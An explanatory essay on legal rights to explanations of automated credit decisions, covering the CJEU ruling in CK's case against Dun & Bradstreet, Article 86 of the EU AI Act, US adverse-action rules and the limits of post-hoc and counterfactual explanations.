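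Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to tell CK more. It had told her a score and said that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court found that CK couldn't understand from this how the company had arrived at her score. The company told her nothing more, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK then sued the city.

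The information also seemed wrong. Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK a score that indicated very good credit, yet the actual assessment had led the operator to doubt that she could pay €10 a month. The Vienna court that heard her case asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether she had a right to information she could check. It reasoned that without such a right, any company could send people false information.

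An expert appointed by the Vienna court had listed what CK would need:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth and address
- the mathematical formula for the score
- the value that the company gave her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value, as when everyone between certain ages gets the same points.

With these, CK could recalculate her score. The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. Many formulas give the right result for one person, so a company could invent one afterwards that produces her score. An invented formula is much less likely to match hundreds of other people's scores, provided the list includes the data behind them.

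### Handing over a formula is not explaining

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR gives people in CK's position a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had argued in 2017 that the law contained no such right for specific decisions. A company must now explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language.

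Sending her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy this duty, because neither is short and clear enough. The company can't use the complexity of the calculation as an excuse. The Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept a counterfactual explanation, which states how far different data would have changed the result.

The Court thus treated disclosure and explanation as different duties. CK has a right to see her personal data and the credit profile the company produced from them. If Dun & Bradstreet had merely failed to send her the real profile, it could correct that by sending it. But the company would also have to explain why the real profile differed from the favourable result it had told her about, and its files may not contain that explanation.

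The expert's list, with its formula and a year of other people's scores, would let a statistician check the company's account, but most people would learn little from it. A sentence about what a higher income would have changed could meet the Court's standard and would be easy to understand, but CK couldn't tell from it whether it was true.

### Does "actually applied" mean faithful?

The phrase rules out an explanation that is plausible but inaccurate. If Dun & Bradstreet weighted CK's data unequally, it can't satisfy the Court by describing equal weighting, even if that sounds reasonable.

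It is less clear how much of the process the explanation has to match. One of the two banks with the two-of-three rule stops testing as soon as the result is certain. If an applicant would fail all three tests, it can refuse her without checking her account history. It can still truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan by passing the income and history tests, and the Court would apparently accept such a statement. But the Court also requires the company to make clear which of her data it used, and a letter saying that the bank had used her history would be false. The ruling therefore seems to require the explanation to describe accurately the inputs and the outline of the procedure, but not every calculation.

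The Vienna court had asked whether the information a person receives must let them verify that the decision was based on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union restated the duty to explain and added that people can check their personal data under the separate right of access. It did not say that they must be able to check the explanation, so CK is owed a true account but perhaps not the means to verify it.

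The ruling also requires a company that invokes trade secrets or other people's privacy to give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, and the Court held that EU law doesn't allow this. The Vienna court had proposed that a judge could use the same arrangement, which it called a "black box", to check the company's account. The Court of Justice spoke only of balancing the interests involved, but an authority that has the formula and the other scores could carry out the expert's check without showing them to CK.

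The Court requires an explanation to be both short and accurate, and it doesn't accept complexity as an excuse, but it did not consider what happens if no summary of a model's calculation can be both. A bank with such a model could switch to one that people can read. It could also try to satisfy the duty with a few tested counterfactuals, but the ruling leaves open whether those would be enough.

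### The AI Act and American credit law

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a second right. People can ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, according to the consolidated text of July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The right covers decisions that organisations base on output from most systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

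Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The GDPR's right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, so Article 86 matters most when a person makes the final decision. Recital 171 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*, refers to decisions based "mainly" on a system's output. The decisions of a loan officer who nearly always follows the model's estimate would be an example.

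The article contains no phrase like "actually applied". A bank might tell an applicant that a model estimated her risk, that an officer reviewed the estimate, and that her income and debts were the main elements. She would know what part the model played, but not why it put her risk at 23 per cent. Judges may interpret "meaningful" to require more, as they did with the same word in the GDPR.

For now, the right has little practical effect. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the sections that determine which systems are high-risk. For the systems that Article 86 covers, those sections apply from 2 December 2027. While the postponement was still a proposal, the Commission explained in slides included in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025) that Article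 86 might already apply but would have no practical effect, because no system would yet count as high-risk. The same reasoning fits the final law.

Even after that date, the Act will cover high-risk systems already in use only if their design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. A bank that keeps its present model unchanged may therefore not have to explain its decisions under Article 86 in 2028.

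American law has required reasons for much longer. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the reasoning behind the 1976 amendments to that act. Applicants should learn, for example, that they have moved or changed jobs too recently, or already owe too much, rather than only that they don't meet a lender's standards.

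A lender must state its specific principal reasons for a refusal. In a 2023 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) quoted the existing rule that these reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The rule doesn't settle how to choose the principal factors when two facts count against an applicant only in combination.

The CFPB has also addressed what happens when a lender can't explain its model, which the European judges did not. In 2022 it told lenders that they couldn't excuse themselves by calling their technology "too complicated or opaque to understand", as the ABA Banking Journal (2022) reported. A note on the CFPB's *Innovation spotlight* goes further and says the law doesn't let lenders use technology if they can't give accurate reasons for its decisions. On this view, a bank with an unexplainable model has to stop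 using it for credit decisions.

The CFPB has since archived that page with a warning that it may be outdated. But the duty to give accurate reasons comes from the act and from Regulation B, the rule that implements it. The page and the circulars only interpret that duty. The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes that took effect on 21 July, none of which concerns the notice of reasons.

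One of the changes does make the accuracy of each notice more important. The CFPB removed the "effects test", under which a lender could break the rule through a practice that harmed one group more than others, even unintentionally. Comparing thousands of decisions can reveal a bias that no single notice mentions, but such a comparison now counts for less under this regulation.

| | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 | US credit law |
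|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Based solely on automated processing, with serious effects | Based on the output of certain high-risk systems, with serious effects | Refusals of credit, whatever the technology |
| What the person can demand | The procedure and principles actually applied | The system's role and the decision's main elements | The principal reasons, accurately described |
| Position in December 2026 | In force | No practical effect until December 2027 | In force |

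### Explanations made afterwards

A bank that uses a neural network would usually try to meet these duties with a post-hoc explanation. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, argue that laws requiring such explanations promise more than they can deliver. They cite a Canadian bill that would have required "the reasons or principal factors that led to the prediction". Meeting that requirement would mean identifying the cause of an output, which Babic and Cohen think the usual tools can't do.

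Babic and Cohen mainly criticize tools like LIME, which in effect imitate the bank's model with a simpler one. The simpler model can't match the bank's for every possible applicant, and it supplies the reasons even though the bank's model decided the case. They call these explanations "insincere-by-design".

Babic and Cohen add that these explanations are not unique, come after the fact, and can't support blame. To decide whether to resent a loan officer's refusal, an applicant needs to know why he refused. She might accept a refusal based on her debts but not one based on her accent. A simplified model can show her that debts would account for the refusal without showing that they caused it. Babic and Cohen would rather have lawmakers choose openly between readable models and more accurate ones than accept the "fool's gold" of post-hoc explanations.

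This is a strong objection to presenting an imitation's reasons as the bank's own. But two models that differ on some cases may still agree about this applicant, and the bank can check by running its real model on her case and similar ones. A post-hoc explanation also doesn't need a second model. If the bank reruns its own network with an income of £31,000 and the estimate falls to 19 per cent, it can tell her that she would have got the loan with that income and an otherwise identical file. That is true of the model used to refuse her, even though the bank worked it out afterwards and could have chosen to tell her something else.

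A tested statement of this kind shows only that a certain change would have reversed the decision in her case. It doesn't show that her income was the only reason, or the most important one. She also has reason to ask who chose the change to test.

### Good reasons, whatever the cause

An organisation could justify a decision by showing that it was right, instead of explaining why it happened. But a reason that justifies a decision may not explain it. Suppose a reviewer finds that the applicant's debts are 50 per cent of her income, and that the bank's published policy is to avoid lending above 40. Her debts justify the refusal under that policy. But when an engineer lowers the debts in her file and reruns the network, the estimate falls only to 22 per cent, which is not enough to change the decision. Changing her address instead lowers the estimate to 18 per cent.

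Justification has a clear advantage when a model's calculation is too complicated to summarise, because the reviewer doesn't need to understand the network. The applicant can also challenge the justification, for example by disputing the figure for her debts or pointing out that the bank lent to someone who owed more.

Sometimes this is all that a person needs. If the law grants a benefit to everyone under a certain income, and a claimant's income is above it, how a program reached its refusal hardly matters. Nor does it matter much how a network detected a tumour in a scan if a biopsy has confirmed it. In both cases, someone can establish the right answer independently of the system.

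A loan is different because a bank is largely free to choose its customers, and it can find a respectable reason afterwards for refusing almost anyone. An applicant who suspects she was refused because of her address or her sex gains nothing from hearing that her debts would have been a sufficient reason. The explanation would also mislead her, since the network would still refuse her if she paid off the debts and applied again.

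American courts guard against this problem when they review government agencies. Babic and Cohen cite *SEC v. Chenery*, a 1943 Supreme Court ruling under which a court may uphold an agency's action only on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted, not on a better reason its lawyers think of later. The ruling doesn't bind banks, but it shows that lawyers distinguished between the original reasons for a decision and later justifications long before anyone had to do so for a neural network.

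A justification can also be tested against other cases. If the bank approved 300 of the last 1,000 applicants whose debts were above 40 per cent of their income, its policy on debt did not decide those cases. The bank might still have good grounds for treating this applicant differently, but it would have to state them. In a single case, a justification shows only that the outcome meets a stated standard. Finding out whether the standard had anything to do with the outcome requires evidence of what the system did.

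### Records that someone else can rerun

That evidence exists only if somebody kept it. For a loan decision, the bank would need to store the applicant's data as the model received them, the exact version of the model, the approval cutoff and the result. The record for a language model's reply would need more, including any random draws used to generate it. The expert in CK's case was in effect asking for this kind of record, adapted to a scoring formula.

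With such a record, an examiner can do four things that no letter of reasons makes possible:

1. Run the stored model on the stored data and confirm that it gives the stored result.
2. Compare the data with the applicant's own documents, to find a missing account or a wrong income.
3. Correct or change an entry and see whether the decision changes.
4. Run the same version on other applicants' data, to see whether the bank treated them by the same rule.

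The third test is the most useful to an applicant because she can propose the change herself instead of relying on the bank to choose one. She can ask about her address even if the bank would prefer to discuss her debts.

The company could cheat by giving the examiner a different model from the one it used. As a safeguard, when the company uses a model, it could give the regulator a digital fingerprint of the model's files, a short code calculated from their contents. Anyone who later receives the files can recalculate the code, and altered files would almost certainly give a different one. A matching code doesn't prove that the company used that model for a particular decision, but the first test would probably expose a substitute if the examiner repeated it on enough past decisions.

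To rerun past decisions, a bank that retrains its model every month has to keep every version, and the more personal data it stores, the more a thief can steal. Few applicants could run the tests themselves, so someone has to pay an examiner. The tests also don't explain why the network learned to treat an address as it does, or show whether that treatment is fair. If the stored data are wrong and nobody notices, the rerun will repeat the mistake.

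A rerun also helps only if someone can act on it. The GDPR gives people subject to these automated decisions the right to have a human intervene, express their point of view and contest the decision. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the main purpose of the explanation is to let them use those rights. They can't use them effectively if the reviewer only reads the model's result back to them. The reviewer needs the power to correct the file, order tests and depart from the model's result.

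Suppose the applicant shows that the bank overlooked an old account. The reviewer corrects the file, and the estimate falls from 23 to 21 per cent, which is still above the limit. The applicant then produces a signed contract that guarantees her income for three years. The model has no input for such a contract, so rerunning it won't help, and the reviewer must decide how much the contract matters. If he considers the case afresh and writes down his grounds, he is giving reasons for a new decision of his own rather than adding a justification to the network's. He may still be mistaken about those reasons, as people often are, and may give the network's 21 per cent more weight than he realises.

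If the bank kept no record, neither the applicant nor the bank can show whether the model assessed her correctly. It would be fair to resolve that doubt in her favour, since only the bank could have kept the record.
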